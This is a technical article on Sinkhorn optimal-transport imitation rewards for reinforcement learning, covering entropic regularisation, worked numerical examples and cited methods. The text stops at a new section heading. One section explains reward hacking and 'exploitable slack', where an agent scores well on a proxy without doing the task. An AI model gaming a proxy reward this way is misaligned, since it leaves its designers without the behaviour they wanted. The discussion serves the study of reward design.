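# Entropic smoothing in Sinkhorn imitation rewards: learning signal, precision and exploitable slack

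## What is a Sinkhorn imitation reward?

A Sinkhorn imitation reward is a training signal for an agent that learns a task by imitating an expert. After each episode, an algorithm matches the states the agent visited with the states in a recorded demonstration, and each visited state earns a reward equal to minus the cost of its match. The matching comes from optimal transport, which studies how to rearrange one distribution of mass into another at the lowest total cost. The reward is named after Richard Sinkhorn, whose 1967 work on rescaling the rows and columns of a table underlies the algorithm.

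Sinkhorn's algorithm solves a slightly altered transport problem, in which an entropy term spreads each state's match over several expert states. The regularisation strength ε sets how wide the spread is. The spreading makes the matching smooth and quick to compute, but the reward may then not distinguish an exact copy of the expert's behaviour from an almost exact one.

### Learning from a demonstration

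In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over time. Someone has to supply the reward, which is difficult for many tasks. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a block and set it down at a target. Scoring every moment of the movement may be impractical, but a person can show the arm how to do the task. Imitation learning starts from such demonstrations.

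Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the policy to give the expert's action in each of the expert's states. Small mistakes then lead the agent into states outside the demonstration, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors compound. An agent that practises in the environment can learn to recover from its mistakes, but it needs a reward to do so, and the demonstration contains only states and sometimes actions. The designer therefore has to build the reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with the expert's.

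One way to compare an agent with an expert is to compare how often each visits each state. Many older methods use divergences that compare these frequencies point by point, which works badly when the agent and the expert visit different states, as they usually do early in training. For two distributions that each sit on a single point, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever the points differ, however close they are. Optimal transport gives the distance between the points, so the agent's score improves as it moves closer to the expert.

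### The ground cost and the transport plan

Suppose the agent, or learner, visited n states in an episode and the expert demonstration has m states. The ground cost C_ij of matching learner state i to expert state j is a distance-like number, such as the squared distance between two positions or one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of sensor readings. Some methods match state–action pairs or pairs of consecutive states instead, but the arithmetic is the same, so "state" refers to any of these below.

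The transport plan P is an n × m table whose entry P_ij is the mass moved from learner state i to expert state j. Each row sums to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so the total mass is one and all states within a trajectory have equal weight. The column sums require every expert state to receive its share of mass. Without them, an agent could reach one expert state, stay there, and match perfectly for the rest of the episode. The row and column sums ignore order, however, so in the basic method a trajectory played backwards matches as well as one played forwards if the ground cost compares single states.

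The exact problem is to choose the table with these totals that minimises the sum of C_ij P_ij. Its solution, the exact plan, is sparse. Cuturi (2013) recalls in *Sinkhorn Distances* that, for two sets of d points, there is an optimal plan with at most 2d − 1 non-zero entries out of d², so most states have only one or two partners. However, general solvers need time that grows roughly as d³ log d to find it. Matching a 1,000-step episode with a demonstration of the same length gives a table of a million entries, and training needs a new table after every episode.

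### The entropy term

Cuturi's remedy was to add an entropy term to the objective. In the convention adopted here, the regularised problem is to choose P, with the same row and column totals, so as to minimise

Σ C_ij P_ij + ε Σ P_ij (log P_ij − 1).

The second sum is smallest when the mass is spread evenly over the whole table and grows as the mass gathers in a few entries. Raising ε therefore makes the plan more even but increases the matching cost, and setting ε = 0 recovers the exact problem. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), a set of course notes, describes the added term as a penalty on concentrated plans that makes the problem smooth and strictly convex. Strict convexity means that there is exactly one best plan. The slope of P log P also tends to minus infinity as P approaches zero, so in the best plan each learner state sends at least a little mass to every expert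 state, including those that look nothing like it.

Papers write the entropy term in several ways. Some subtract ε times the plan's entropy, while others add ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan and the table that pairs states independently. With the totals fixed, these expressions differ by a constant, so they select the same plan, as Zhu and colleagues point out. They give different objective values, however, so values from papers that use different forms are not directly comparable. The reward uses only the plan and the ground cost, so the choice does not affect it.

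### Sinkhorn's algorithm

The "− 1" in the formula earns its place when one looks for the minimum. The derivative of P(log P − 1) is log P, so at the best plan C_ij + ε log P_ij must equal one number that depends only on the row plus one that depends only on the column. Rearranged, this says that each entry of the plan is exp(−C_ij/ε) multiplied by a row factor and a column factor. The only unknowns left are n row factors and m column factors, and the algorithm finds them by turns:

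1. Replace each cost C_ij by exp(−C_ij/ε). Cheap matches become large entries and dear ones small entries.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to 1/n.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to 1/m. This disturbs the row totals a little.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when both sets of totals hold to within a chosen tolerance.

A two-point example, calculated for illustration and not taken from a published result, shows one pass. The expert's states lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the learner's lie at 0 and 0.6. The ground cost is squared distance, and ε is 0.5. The learner state at 0 has costs of 0 and 1 to the two expert states, and the learner state at 0.6 has costs of 0.36 and 0.16. Each row and column of the transport plan should total 0.5.

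| Stage | Learner 0, expert 0 | Learner 0, expert 1 | Learner 0.6, expert 0 | Learner 0.6, expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| After exponentiating | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.487 | 0.726 |
| After rescaling rows | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| After rescaling columns | 0.343 | 0.083 | 0.157 | 0.417 |
| After many passes | 0.384 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.384 |

After rescaling the rows, the columns add up to 0.64 and 0.36, because the learner state at 0 puts much more weight on the expert state at 0 than on the one at 1, while the learner state at 0.6 puts only slightly more weight on the expert state at 1. Rescaling the columns corrects the column sums but leaves the rows adding up to about 0.43 and 0.57. A second pass brings the row sums to 0.48 and 0.52, and the table soon stops changing.

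That steady shrinking is general. A theorem in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the standard textbook on these methods, shows that the error falls by at least a fixed proportion at every pass, from any positive starting values. This proportion gets smaller as ε goes to zero. *Linear Time Sinkhorn Divergences using Positive Features* (2020) also notes that the number of passes needed for a given precision depends on how large the costs are relative to ε. Rounding often causes trouble before slow convergence does. With a cost of 1 and ε of 0.001, the first step computes exp(−1000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, and a later step may then divide by zero. Working with logarithms throughout largely avoids this.

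Implementations differ widely in how many passes the loop makes. Cuturi fixed the number at 20 in his experiments on handwritten digits and called it arbitrary, while one of the imitation methods described below allows up to 20,000. If the loop stops early, the table's totals are slightly wrong, so some states count slightly more than others.

### From the plan to a reward

Once the plan is known, the Sinkhorn reward of learner state i is

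r_i = − Σ_j C_ij P_ij,

the sum running over all the expert states. Each possible partner contributes its cost, weighted by the mass that the plan sends there. The entropy term has shaped the plan but does not appear in the reward. Added up over the trajectory, the rewards give minus the total matching cost under the regularised plan, or minus the transport-only cost.

In the two-point example, the learner state at 0 receives a reward of −0.116 and the one at 0.6 receives −0.103. The state at 0 coincides with an expert state, so its reward would be zero under the exact plan. Its reward is negative here because the regularised plan sends a mass of 0.116 from it to the expert state at 1.

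This reward differs from an ordinary one in two ways. It can be computed only after the episode ends, because the plan needs all the learner's states before it can match any of them, and each state's reward depends on every other state in the trajectory. For example, moving the second learner state from 0.6 to 1 raises the reward of the unchanged state at 0 from −0.116 to −0.060. Entropy is only one cause of such shifts. If the second learner state is at −0.5, even the exact plan matches it with the expert state at 0, because that minimizes the total transport cost. The learner state at 0 must then be matched with the expert state at 1, and its reward drops to −0.5. The column totals cause this kind of shift at any value of ε.

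A Sinkhorn reward violates the standard reinforcement learning assumption that a given state and action earn the same reward, at least on average, whenever they occur. Papagiannis and Li (2020), who introduced the method in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, acknowledge that the same state–action pair can receive significantly different rewards in different trajectories, and they expected this to make learning harder.

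### How Sinkhorn Imitation Learning works

Papagiannis and Li's method, Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL), matches state–action pairs. In each cycle, the current policy produces a batch of complete trajectories, and SIL pairs each one with a randomly chosen expert trajectory, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. SIL runs the Sinkhorn algorithm on each pair of trajectories and uses the result to compute a reward for every state–action pair in the learner's trajectory. It then updates the ground cost, followed by the policy.

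SIL learns its ground cost. A small neural network, the critic, turns every state–action pair into a list of 5, 10 or 30 numbers. The cost of a match is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists, so it lies between 0 and 2. In each cycle, the critic takes one step to raise the total matching cost between learner and expert, and the policy takes one step to lower it. This resembles generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method in which a network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. GAIL needs that network's output to estimate the distance between the two, whereas SIL computes the distance directly with Sinkhorn's algorithm and learns only the ground cost. Papagiannis and Li added the critic to give a more discriminating signal, partly to address the shifting rewards.

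SIL updates its policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones. TRPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from trajectories the current policy has just produced. This suits a reward that is specific to one trajectory, but it needs a lot of data. Each cycle used about 50,000 simulator steps, and training ran for 250 cycles on four walking and running tasks and 350 on a fifth, a humanoid. On these tasks SIL performed comparably with rival adversarial methods.

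SIL shifts and rescales the reward given by the formula. Each row of the plan sums to 1/L for a trajectory of length L, so individual rewards are tiny. SIL adds 2/L to each reward to make it non-negative, doubles the result, and divides it by a running standard deviation. Papagiannis and Li found that a non-negative reward helped in environments that call for a survival bonus. They give the range of the doubled reward as 0 to 4, but with a plan of total mass one it would be 0 to 4/L. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this difference unimportant. More seriously, their implementation details give no value for the regularisation parameter, so readers cannot tell from the paper how blurred SIL's plans were.

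Several later methods keep the reward but change other parts of the algorithm. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) drops the learned critic and the expert's actions. Its method, Observational Off-Policy Sinkhorn (OOPS), matches pairs of consecutive states under a fixed cost and reuses old trajectories without recomputing their rewards, on the assumption that the policy keeps improving. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) combines trajectory-matching rewards with behaviour cloning, and trained real robots from one demonstration and an hour of practice. Zhu and colleagues' survey describes other methods. Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR) adds such rewards to existing datasets, after applying an exponential that removes the rewards' dependence on trajectory length. TemporalOT forbids matches between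 distant time steps, which restores some of the order that the basic plan ignores. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL) is similar, but it matches states greedily as they arrive and uses no entropy term, so it has no ε.

### Converting the notation

These papers write the regularisation strength in ways that are easy to confuse, since the same Greek letter can mean opposite things.

| Work | Symbol | What it controls | A larger value gives | In terms of ε |
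|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuturi | λ | Weight on the cost relative to the entropy | A sharper plan | ε = 1/λ |
| Papagiannis and Li | β | How far the plan's entropy may fall below its maximum | A sharper plan | No fixed value |
| Chang and colleagues | λ | Weight on the entropy | A more spread-out plan | ε = λ |
| Zhu and colleagues | ε | Weight on the entropy | A more spread-out plan | The same ε |

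Cuturi's objective weights the entropy by 1/λ, so ε is 1/λ. On the digits, the best λ was usually 9 divided by the median ground cost, which makes ε about 11 per cent of that median. Stating ε as a fraction of a typical cost is generally useful because the plan depends only on the ratio C/ε. An ε of 0.05 is small if costs run to 100 and large if they run to 0.1.

SIL's β is a limit, while the other symbols are weights. The plan's entropy must be at least the sum of the two trajectories' entropies minus β. At β = 0 the plan must pair states independently, which is the most blurred plan possible, and a large β allows an exact plan. For a given pair of trajectories, a binding limit corresponds to some ε, but the same β may correspond to a different ε for another pair. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the problem with a weight, and Cuturi notes that meeting a limit requires a search over weights.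 Papagiannis and Li do not describe such a search, so the number they gave their solver may in practice have been a weight.

The formula in the OOPS paper has a sign error. Chang and colleagues subtract λ times the entropy but print the entropy without its usual minus sign, which taken literally would favour concentrated plans. Their text says that a larger λ "blurs out the transport matrix", so they intended the usual sign, and their λ is ε, with a default of 0.05.

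### Reward hacking and exploitable slack

A designer who uses a Sinkhorn reward wants the agent to do the expert's task, but rewards it for resembling the expert's recorded behavior. When one quantity stands in for another, an agent may find ways to raise the stand-in without serving the real aim, which is known as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the stand-in the proxy reward, and they call it unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. If the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, this condition can hold only when one of the two rewards is constant.

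Skalse and colleagues also showed that a proxy is usually unsafe even if its only flaw is that it leaves out fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes. A blurred transport plan leaves out distinctions of about that kind. Their theorem does not carry over directly, because it relies on the total reward being linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, while a Sinkhorn reward changes with the rest of the trajectory.

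Nearly every useful reward is hackable in this sense, so the label alone is of little use to a designer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is then hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. In imitation learning, the expert is the natural reference policy.

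Exploitable slack is a looser concept based on the same comparison. A reward has slack if behaviour that is worse at the task can score at least as well as exact imitation of the demonstration, whether or not any agent has found that behaviour. Slack includes ties, which the threshold definition leaves out, because a reward that scores a worse trajectory the same as the expert's gives the agent no incentive to switch from one to the other.

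A near-miss, a trajectory close to the expert's under the ground cost but not identical, may or may not be a case of slack. A walking robot that bends its knee two degrees less than the expert still walks, but a gripper that closes two millimetres short of the block lifts nothing, even if its positions match the demonstration almost perfectly throughout. The ground cost may be equally small for both deviations, and they can be told apart only by reference to the task, which the agent never sees.

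## What does the regularisation strength do to the plan and to each state's reward?

The ground cost determines how close a near-miss is to the expert. The regularisation strength ε determines how much of a learner state's mass goes to its best-matched expert state rather than to the others, and so which costs enter its reward. The reward is usually the cost of a single match when ε is tiny, and the average cost to the whole demonstration when ε is huge.

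### The form of the plan

Sinkhorn's algorithm works because each entry of the regularised plan is exp(−C_ij/ε) multiplied by a row factor and a column factor. With u_i for the row factor and v_j for the column factor, as in *Optimal transport problems regularized by generic convex functions* (2020), the plan is

P_ij = u_i · exp(−C_ij/ε) · v_j.

In physics, this shape is called a Gibbs distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with energy. Here cost corresponds to energy and ε to temperature.

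The row and column factors make single entries hard to read, but they cancel in a ratio. For two learner states i and k and two expert states j and l,

(P_ij · P_kl) / (P_il · P_kj) = exp((C_il + C_kj − C_ij − C_kl)/ε).

The bracket on the right is the extra cost of swapping partners so that i goes with l and k with j. If the swap adds 1 to the cost, the ratio is about 22,000 at ε = 0.1 and only 2.7 at ε = 1. These ratios and the totals determine the whole plan, so ε affects the plan only through the swap costs divided by ε.

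Multiplying row i of the plan by n gives matching probabilities p_ij that sum to one, and the Sinkhorn reward becomes −(1/n) Σ_j p_ij C_ij. The sum is a weighted average of costs, and ε sets the weights.

### The two limits

As ε goes to zero, swaps that add cost become infinitely unfavourable and the plan converges to an exact plan. If several exact plans tie, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves that the limit is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. *Entropic regularization of Monge's problem* (2026) notes that this result can fail for continuous distributions, but it applies here because a recorded trajectory has finitely many states.

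When two plans tie on total cost, the choice between them can change each state's reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert's states lie at 1 and 2, the learner runs one step behind at 0 and 1, and the ground cost is plain distance. Matching in order costs as much in total as sending 0 to 2 and leaving 1 where it is. An exact solver may return either plan, depending on its internal details, with rewards of −0.5 and −0.5 for the first or −1 and 0 for the second. The regularised plan always splits each learner state's mass evenly between the two expert states, at every ε above zero, which gives rewards of −0.75 and −0.25.

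As ε grows without limit, exp(−C_ij/ε) approaches one for every pair, and the plan approaches the independent plan, with mass 1/(nm) in every cell. Each learner state then earns −1/n times its average cost to all m expert states. Its reward no longer depends on the rest of the trajectory, which removes the shifting rewards that worried Papagiannis and Li, but it also no longer depends on which expert state the learner has reached. If the cost is squared distance, the reward is highest at the mean of the expert states.

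Between these limits, raising ε never lowers the total transport-only cost of a given trajectory, but it can increase the reward of individual states. In the earlier example with learner states at −0.5 and 0, the state at 0 has a reward of −0.5 under the exact plan. At ε = 0.5, part of its mass goes to the expert state at the same position, and its reward rises to −0.37. The other state's reward falls from −0.125 to −0.39.

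### What an exact copy pays

Entropic smoothing gives even a perfect imitation a positive transport cost. In the two-point example, suppose the learner's states are at 0 and 1, exactly where the expert's are. Swapping their partners adds 2 to the cost, so the ratio above equals exp(2/ε). By symmetry, each correct match has exp(1/ε) times the mass of each wrong one, so the probability of a wrong match is 1/(1 + exp(1/ε)). A wrong match costs 1 and a correct one costs 0, so this probability is also the self-cost, which is the transport-only cost of an exact copy. The two states share this cost equally, and each gets a reward of minus half of it.

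A second useful number is the effective number of matches, 1/Σ_j p_ij², which is 1 when a learner state is matched to a single expert state and m when its mass is spread evenly over m expert states. The values below are illustrative calculations.

| ε | Probability of the correct match | Self-cost | Effective number of matches per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.04 |
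| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.65 |
| Limit of large ε | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The self-cost is negligible at ε = 0.1 and more than two thousand times larger at ε = 0.5. A designer who changes ε by a factor of five may therefore see no effect or a large one, depending on the starting value.

*On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* (Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) instead measures blur by the plan's entropy, scaled from 0 for a one-to-one matching to 1 for the independent plan. The example scores 0.13 at ε = 0.25 and 0.53 at ε = 0.5. The effective number of matches indicates less blur at ε = 0.5 because it squares the probabilities, which gives little weight to small ones.

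### Two sources of partial credit

The ground cost is one of two easily confused reasons that a near-miss scores almost as well as an exact copy, and it has this effect even without entropy. If the first learner state stays at 0 and the second moves from 1 to 0.9, the second state's cost under the exact plan is half of 0.1², or 0.005, compared with 0.08 if it moves to 0.6. This gradual increase in cost gives an agent a direction in which to improve.

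Entropy alone cannot produce this grading. If the ground cost were 0 for identical states and 1 for all others, states at 0.9 and 0.6 would have identical rows in the cost table and receive identical rewards at every ε. Entropy does add a penalty for spurious matches, which applies to the exact copy as well as the near-miss.

| Second learner state | Cost at ε = 0 | Cost at ε = 0.25 | Cost at ε = 0.5 |
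|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.133 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.219 |

Smoothing greatly narrows the relative gap between the exact copy and the near-miss. At ε = 0 the exact copy has zero transport cost and the near-miss does not, while at ε = 0.5 the near-miss has a transport cost only 11 per cent higher. But the absolute gap grows with ε, from 0.005 to 0.011 and then 0.013, because moving the second state towards the first lowers the transport cost of a swap, and the recomputed plan sends more mass to the wrong partners. At ε = 0.25 this move raises the probability of a wrong match from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent.

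The result changes if the plan stays fixed while the state moves. Going from 1 to 0.9 also brings the state closer to the expert state at 0, which receives 1.8 per cent of its mass, and this reduces the penalty for the move from 0.005 to 0.0032. The penalty therefore depends on whether the agent's updates respond to a fixed plan or a recomputed one, though at larger ε the near-miss can receive the higher reward in both cases.

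Published measurements show the partial credit but not how much of it comes from entropic smoothing. Chang and colleagues added random noise of increasing size to an expert policy's actions and compared the Sinkhorn reward of the resulting trajectories with the true task reward. The two were strongly correlated in every environment, so worse copies earned less. A graded ground cost would produce the same pattern even with an exact plan.

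The shape of the ground cost determines how much a small error matters. Under squared distance, the cost of a deviation of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of the cost of a deviation of 1. Under the square root of distance, which Chang and colleagues chose, it is a tenth. Switching to a squared-distance version lowered their agents' final returns by 12 to 48 per cent across five walking and running tasks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of shape, because changing the distance while keeping ε at 0.05 also changes how blurred the plan is.

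### How large the extra cost can get

With n equally weighted states on each side, the regularised plan's transport-only cost exceeds the exact minimum by at most ε log n. The regularised plan minimises transport cost minus ε times entropy, so its transport cost can be higher than an exact plan's only if its entropy is also higher, and then by at most ε times the difference in entropy. That difference is at most log n, because a one-to-one matching has entropy log n and the independent plan has the maximum, 2 log n.

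The bound holds for every ε and every ground cost, but it is often loose. In the two-point example, the bound is 0.35 at ε = 0.5, where the true excess is 0.12, and 0.07 at ε = 0.1, where the true excess is 0.00005. For a 1,000-step episode at ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.35. How much that matters depends on the size of the costs.

The true excess falls so much faster in the example because the problem is finite. Cominetti and San Martín proved in 1994 that in such problems the regularised solution approaches an exact one exponentially fast as ε shrinks, but their proof gave no usable constants. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, supplied them. Let Δ be the gap in total cost between the best one-to-one matching and the next best that is not tied with it. For n equally weighted states on each side and a total mass of one, Weed's theorem says that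 if ε is at most Δ/(1 + log n), then the excess is at most

Δ · exp(1 + log n − Δ/ε).

In the two-point example Δ is 1, so the theorem applies below ε = 0.59. At ε = 0.1 it bounds the excess by 0.00025, which is about five times the true value and far below the simple bound of 0.07.

The condition on ε is hard to meet with real demonstrations. Suppose 1,000 expert states are evenly spaced along a line of length 1 and matched to an exact copy of themselves, with squared distance as the ground cost. Swapping the partners of two neighbours adds only 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the total cost, so Weed's theorem applies only when ε is below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. No practical ε is small enough to reach the exponential regime. Instead, away from the ends of the line, each state's matches form a bell curve with variance ε/2, and the self-cost is about ε/2. At ε = 0.001, the self-cost is about 0.0005 and the effective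 number of matches is near 80. These calculations are approximate and illustrative, but they agree with Rigollet's remark, reported by Weed, that the slow bound is tight for an infinite-dimensional version of the problem.

Weed also constructed a finite example in which the plan stays blurred even at small ε. Matching state i with expert state i or i + 1 has zero cost, and any other match has cost 1. Only the correct one-to-one matching has zero total cost, but shifting every match one step along raises the total to 1, however long the chain. Weed shows that in this case ε must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of states, before the plan settles on the correct matching. A demonstration whose consecutive states look almost alike has a similar structure, and lagging by one step is a natural error for a learner.

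On the other side of the ledger is computing time. *Computational Optimal Transport* reports a guarantee by Altschuler and colleagues that Sinkhorn's algorithm, followed by a step that repairs the totals, comes within τ of the exact cost after a number of passes that grows as log n/τ³. Halving the permitted error multiplies the guaranteed work by eight. (The textbook prints the required ε as 4 log n/τ, which must be upside down, since a smaller error calls for a smaller ε.)

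The error on actual trajectories can be smaller than the worst case. Weed calls it a puzzle that Cuturi obtained accurate results on real data with more regularisation than the theory allows. Chang and colleagues compared solvers on trajectories of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that Sinkhorn plans had lower transport costs than PWIL's greedy matching up to an ε of about 0.4. At very low ε, they found lower costs than those of a network simplex solver, an exact method. No plan with the correct totals can have a lower cost than an exact one, so numerical error or an early stop in one of the solvers probably explains that result.

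### Why the same ε can be sharp or diffuse

If the expert's two states are 0.1 apart instead of 1, the cost of matching each state in an exact copy to the wrong expert state falls a hundredfold. At ε = 0.1, the probability of a wrong match then rises from 0.00005 to 0.475, so the plan splits each state's mass almost evenly between the two expert states. Recording positions in metres instead of centimetres has a larger effect of the same kind, because it divides squared distances by 10,000.

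Chang and colleagues used ε = 0.05 for all their tasks, but the distance they measured between a trained agent's state transitions and the expert's was about 2.6 for Hopper and about 76 for a simulated humanoid. Their ground cost takes a square root, which reduces this thirtyfold ratio to about five, but the same ε is still unlikely to blur the plan equally on both tasks.

However, the average size of the costs can mislead, because the plan depends only on differences between costs. Adding a constant to a whole row or column of the cost table leaves the plan unchanged, as the row and column factors absorb it. Klein and colleagues show that, for squared distance, moving all the learner's states by the same amount changes the table only in this way. At the same ε, a learner at 10 and 11 therefore has the same plan as a learner at 0 and 1, though its costs are around 100 and its rewards are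 far worse. Setting ε to a tenth of the median cost would make ε 10 for the distant learner, and the probability of a wrong match would be 0.475. The plan would be blurred only because the scaling rule made ε grow with the learner's distance from the expert, which is why Klein and colleagues scale ε by the standard deviation of the costs.

### Why high-dimensional plans are often diffuse

A robot's state may contain hundreds of numbers, and distances between such states tend to be similar. Suppose the d coordinates of all states vary independently and by similar amounts. The average squared distance between two states then grows in proportion to d, because each coordinate adds to it. Only the part of the cost left after removing row and column constants can influence the plan, and this part varies in proportion to √d, because random differences partly cancel. Its variation relative to the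 average cost is 1/√d, which is 58 per cent in three dimensions and 2 per cent in 2,390.

When ε is a tenth of the average cost, a match whose cost is one standard deviation below average receives about 300 times the mass of an average match in three dimensions, but only about 1.2 times the mass in 2,390 dimensions. In the 2,390-dimensional case, with 256 expert states, the effective number of matches is around 245.

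Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, measured comparable blur on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each motion history has 2,390 numbers (ten frames of 239). One of their baseline rewards matches the nine most recent frames with a bank of 256 expert samples. Over the robot's first rollouts, the effective number of matches averaged 218.4 when episodes began from demonstration poses and 239.7 when they began from a fixed standing pose. The closeness to 245 is partly luck, because the joints of a walking body do not move independently. The policy was also untrained, and when a learner's states all resemble one another, the plan has little basis for matching them differently, whatever the dimension.

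The blur need not last through training. Suppose every learner state has one true partner at cost c, while all 255 other expert states lie at cost α. The true partner's matching probability is then

1/(1 + 255 · exp(−(α − c)/ε)).

When ε is a tenth of α and the transport cost to the learner's true partners is four fifths of the cost to the other demonstration states, the plan sends 3 per cent of the learner's mass to the true partners. That share rises to 37 per cent when the transport cost to them is half that to the others, and to 99 per cent when the learner is an exact copy. With a fixed ε, the reward in high dimensions can therefore start close to an average over the demonstration and sharpen abruptly as the learner approaches the demonstration.

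*FOCUS* (2026), an imitation method that also rewards each state by its row of the plan, plots its plans as heatmaps over the course of training. It interprets diffuse plans as signs of either ambiguous matches or rollouts far from the expert's states, which fits this pattern. Matches can remain ambiguous even when the learner's states are close to the expert's, since a walking demonstration passes through nearly the same pose at every stride. An exact copy of the demonstration would still spread its mass over several strides, but this adds almost no transport cost because the ground cost between the matched poses is close to zero.

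## Does a blurred plan make learning faster or better?

The agent does not need a blurred plan to get a dense learning signal. A sparse reward, such as a single point for setting a block down at its target, is zero at almost every step, so an agent may practise for a long time before earning it. Sinkhorn rewards and exact-plan rewards both avoid this problem. Most entries in an exact plan's table are zero, but every learner state still has a match and therefore earns a reward at every step. A graded ground cost such as squared distance also leaves no flat regions where entropy could add a slope.

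Chang and colleagues trained one version of OOPS with DDPG, a learning algorithm that usually does worse than the one used to train their experts. It still performed about as well as the experts on every walking and running task except a simulated humanoid. They took this as a sign that the matching reward can give a stronger learning signal than the task's own reward. But they kept ε at 0.05 in this comparison, so the result supports matching rewards in general and doesn't show what the entropy adds.

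Entropic smoothing saves computing time. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regularised problem takes on the order of n² operations for n states, while exact solvers take roughly n³. Matching short trajectories takes little of the training time. *FOCUS*, which matches windows of 32 steps, used 0.7 per cent of its training time on matching, against 0.16 per cent for a variant that compares states step by step without a plan. Long trajectories take longer to match. OOPS matches whole episodes, which had 1,000 steps in the FOCUS experiments. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, OOPS reached 88 per cent of the expert's return after 10 million simulator steps but only 23 per cent within three hours.

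The best argument that smoothing reduces the number of episodes an agent needs is based on how the plan divides a trajectory's total reward among its states.

### Steadier credit

In the two-point example, suppose that both learner states are at 0.3. The transport cost of matching either one is 0.09 to the expert state at 0 and 0.49 to the expert state at 1. Each expert state must receive half of the mass, so a solver that returns a one-to-one matching assigns one learner state to 0 and the other to 1. Their rewards are −0.045 and −0.245, although the states are identical. The regularised plan gives identical states identical rows at any ε above zero, so each learner state splits its mass evenly and gets a reward of −0.145. The total is −0.29 in both cases. This calculation and the others in this subsection are illustrative.

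Exact ties are rare, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Suppose one learner state stays at 0.3 while the other moves from 0.29 to 0.31. The exact plan always matches the lower state to 0 and the higher one to 1, so the two states swap partners when the moving state passes 0.3.

| ε | Change in the reward of the state that stays at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact plan) | 0.200 |
| 0.005 | 0.152 |
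| 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |

Under the exact plan, moving one state by 0.02 changes the other state's reward by 0.2. The trajectory's total reward changes by only 0.004, because both plans have the same transport cost at the swap. Smoothing therefore matters for algorithms that learn from the reward at each step, but does little for those that use only the total for each episode.

Most current methods are of that kind. They train a value function, a network that takes a state, and often an action, and predicts the total reward still to come. That total includes the current step's reward. With the twins at 0.3 and an exact plan, the network receives two different targets for the same input. Its best single prediction is their average, −0.145, which misses each target by 0.1. These errors cancel over many visits, so the exact plan does not bias the prediction, but it does require more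 data. If the errors are independent, the network needs about 100 visits to bring the average within 0.01 of the right value. The regularised plan supplies the average straight away. By this argument, learning should be faster with the regularised plan, but there is no reason to expect a better final policy.

The effect should be largest early in training. Suppose an untrained robot immediately falls over and lies still, so that all its states are at 0, while the expert's states are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. A one-to-one plan must match these identical states to different expert states across the whole demonstration. Their rewards, multiplied by n, range from 0 to −1, with a mean of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.30. With any amount of entropic smoothing, every state gets the mean reward. Later in training, when the learner's states are close to the expert's, most near-ties are between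 neighbouring expert states. Matching to either gives almost the same reward, so swapping partners changes the rewards very little.

OOPS has another reason to benefit from a blurred plan, because it never recomputes the rewards of old trajectories. If small changes elsewhere in a trajectory can move a state's reward by 0.2, OOPS ends up storing conflicting rewards for similar transitions.

However, the steadier rewards lose useful information. The twins' rewards differ under the exact plan because one of the two states should end up at 1. If the value function's input includes the time step, or anything else that distinguishes the two visits, the network can learn this difference and the agent can use it. Equal rewards of −0.145 remove the difference and can draw both states to the same point between the expert's states.

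Smoothing also solves only part of the problem, because at moderate ε a state's reward still depends on the rest of the trajectory. No exact value function exists for such a reward, so *FOCUS* calls its value function a surrogate.

The experiments in *FOCUS* suggest that learning can depend heavily on how well the reward suits the value function. With squared-difference costs and the reward exp(−cost), the agent reached 82 per cent of the expert's return on a humanoid, but only 1.5 per cent without the value function. With the plain reward, −cost, the value function made results worse. On Ant, the agent reached 1 per cent of the expert's return with it and 60 per cent without it. *FOCUS* attributes this problem to the scale of the plain reward, which is very large early in training and nearly constant close to the expert. Every run used the same blur setting, ε = 0.05, so these differences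 come from the transformation of the reward. They are much larger than any effect yet shown to come from steadier credit.

### How smoothly the plan varies

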